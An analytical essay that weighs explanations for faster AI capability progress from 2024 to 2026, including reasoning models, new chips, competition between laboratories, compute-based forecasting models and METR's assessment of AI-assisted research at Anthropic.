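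The advantage was less clear on METR's measure. OpenAI's o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The intervals around both estimates are wide and overlap, so the true order could easily be the reverse.

There is also some evidence that new chips contributed to the acceleration. The best non-reasoning score barely moved in the year after GPT-4's release, then rose 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, almost as fast as the line for reasoning models. That rise began about when the first models trained on newly ordered H100s were due, but its early part did not require much larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the record in June 2024, took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30% more than GPT-4.

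GPT-4's early lead made progress in 2023 look slower than it was. Other companies improved their models throughout the year, but none passed GPT-4's record score until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did in February 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration is therefore rivals catching up. Competition may have helped them do so by making it easier to raise money and hire staff, or the same catch-up could have happened in any young industry.

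New chips may also have helped laboratories develop reasoning models. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and reasoning models use more computing for each answer. The 2023 surge in chip sales made more chips available for both uses, even if the final training runs were not unusually large.

If new chips had been the main cause, progress should have sped up at about the same time at every company that had them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up later, roughly doubling its pace in late 2025.

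Epoch AI's scores are broadly consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and the first GPT-4o, and about 16 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro, which it released in April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose about 12 points a year from July 2023 to September 2025, and then about 22 points a year until June 2026. Both companies had access to H100s in 2024, so this pattern fits a difference in training methods better than a difference in chips.

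### Whether competition produced the method

Even if a new training method caused the 2024 acceleration, competition may have led companies to develop that method sooner. A company can move researchers and spare chips to a promising idea within weeks, and it can also hire more people. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, which investors might not have funded without competition. If competition did speed up the method, it raised capability scores without changing the trend in training compute.

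DeepSeek and Google released reasoning models within about 130 days of OpenAI's o1-preview, and Anthropic did so within 165 days. If these companies changed course after seeing OpenAI's results, competition can redirect research several times faster than it can get a data center built. If they were already working on similar methods independently, the discovery would probably have come without any one of the laboratories. Release dates are consistent with both explanations, but dated internal plans could distinguish them.

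There is a fairly strong case that the method would have come anyway. OpenAI had already used a form of reinforcement learning on GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 took less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute, so laboratories could have trained such a model on the chips they had in 2022. But finding such a method can still be expensive, because researchers have to try many ideas that fail.

The race may have made reasoning models arrive sooner. Suppose that without it they would have appeared a year later, in September 2025, with the same initial jump in scores and the same growth afterward. Just before that date, the best score would have been about 12 points higher with the race than without it. The lead would then fall to about 8 points and stay there, which is six or seven months of progress at the faster rate.

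### Time horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert growth in computing into growth in capability. Their model has two equations:

*Y = F(A·C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much additional experiments help, and a larger *β* means new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

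If experimental compute keeps growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ/β* times that rate. This gives

*growth rate of Y = ε × (growth rate of C + (λ/β) × growth rate of E)*

where *ε* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. They also infer from the steady growth of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025 that *ε* is constant. The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

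Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant *ε* on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, because each family includes models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly similar rate in both families, though the largest models fell slightly below this trend. The researchers did not consider evidence from two families decisive.

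In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, growth in computing slows from about 2028. If that happens, the model predicts that AI systems will handle month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

Progress in 2024 and 2025 is hard to reconcile with the model. One of the model's premises is that time horizons grow at a constant rate, which the October 2024 break contradicts. In the model, time horizons can grow 40% faster only if the logarithm of compute also grows 40% faster. If compute had been growing 3.5-fold a year, it would have had to grow 5.8-fold a year instead, or 12-fold for progress to double in speed. Training compute shows no such change, and OpenAI's total computing capacity grew roughly fourfold in 2024. That capacity may have grown faster in 2023, but OpenAI has not published an earlier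 figure for comparison.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts past growth in compute and time horizons at three- to fourfold a year. It calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make time horizons about ten times as long as they would have been without the boost from reinforcement learning. Laboratories got this gain without increasing their compute costs any faster than before.

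The model could still be right about the long run. Reinforcement learning may have caused a one-time increase in *A*, after which compute would again determine how fast the time horizon grows. It may also have raised *ε*, which Whitfill and colleagues estimated from two families of models that predate the wide use of reasoning methods. Either change would let the time horizon grow faster for a while with no change in compute.

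For simplicity, the model also assumes no delay between obtaining compute and deploying an AI model, though Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that there must be some. Adding the delay would make the timing fit a race effect, but the known growth in compute would still look too small to explain the acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

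Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

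The scores of unreleased models make the acceleration clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change in speed. The scores of Anthropic's internal models don't fit that interpretation.

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outside estimates are consistent with AI's help becoming more important over time. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. Engineering is only part of research, so this speed-up could hardly have doubled Anthropic's progress on its own in late 2025.

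AI may have been helping much more by the middle of 2026. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

New data centers would speed up progress mainly by making larger training runs possible. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) and Bot Mutiny both report that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR had seen Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, but outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

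Experiments can also speed up progress without making the final training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

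If AI doubled the effective amount of labor and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. The speed of progress would double only if research computing also doubled. Allowing for the added computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Anthropic's total computing capacity grew almost sixfold in 2025, so a large increase in research computing is plausible, although the company has not published how it divides its chips between research and other uses.

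Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one that large-scale reinforcement learning gave OpenAI in 2024, about a year later. The two accelerations are similar in size. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model in February 2025 and gained 8 points with it, so this explanation holds only if the company didn't start using the method on a large scale until later that year.

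### Isolating a late race effect

The timing of the new cause makes a race effect harder to measure. Models trained in the finished buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle were due from about spring 2026, in the middle of METR's year of faster progress. If a model from that period scored far above the old trend, the new campuses could be the reason, but so could AI's help with research or a larger share of chips for experiments.

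A rough calculation shows how little of the acceleration the campuses might explain. Suppose that the best score had been rising 14 points a year and that this doubled to 28. If AI's help accounted for 80% of the increase, everything else would have added about 3 points a year. Using Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share instead, everything else would have added at least 7. If AI's share were 80% but the acceleration were only 1.4-fold, METR's lower estimate, everything else would have added about 1. For comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single recent model, Claude Fable 5, is 7 points wide, from 159 to 166.

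METR's time-horizon estimates have become even less precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was just under five hours, with an interval from less than two hours to more than twenty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

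AI's contribution may be partly a race effect. If competition made reasoning models and coding agents arrive earlier, some of the research they now speed up would otherwise have happened later. The definition of a race effect includes such indirect gains, but the lead-time model does not predict when they occur, because that depends on when AI becomes useful enough to researchers, which can happen at any point between two rounds of construction.

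Customer demand can produce a similar cycle. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Even without a race, higher revenue pays for more computing, which leads to better models and more customers.

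Analysts need data on research inputs as well as test scores to separate these causes. METR (2026) wrote in July that analysts would have to estimate the contributions of human research and training compute before attributing faster progress to AI. Capability scores also lag behind research, because a research gain affects scores only after a company has trained a model that uses it.

Laboratories have begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, which could help explain the acceleration in capability scores. OpenAI released its record in November 2026, going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If loss had fallen at a steady rate while capability scores rose faster, the cause would probably be later training. If loss had also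 fallen faster, that would suggest larger pretraining runs or better pretraining methods. Researchers would still need to know how much compute each model used to tell those two apart, and AI could have helped improve the methods.
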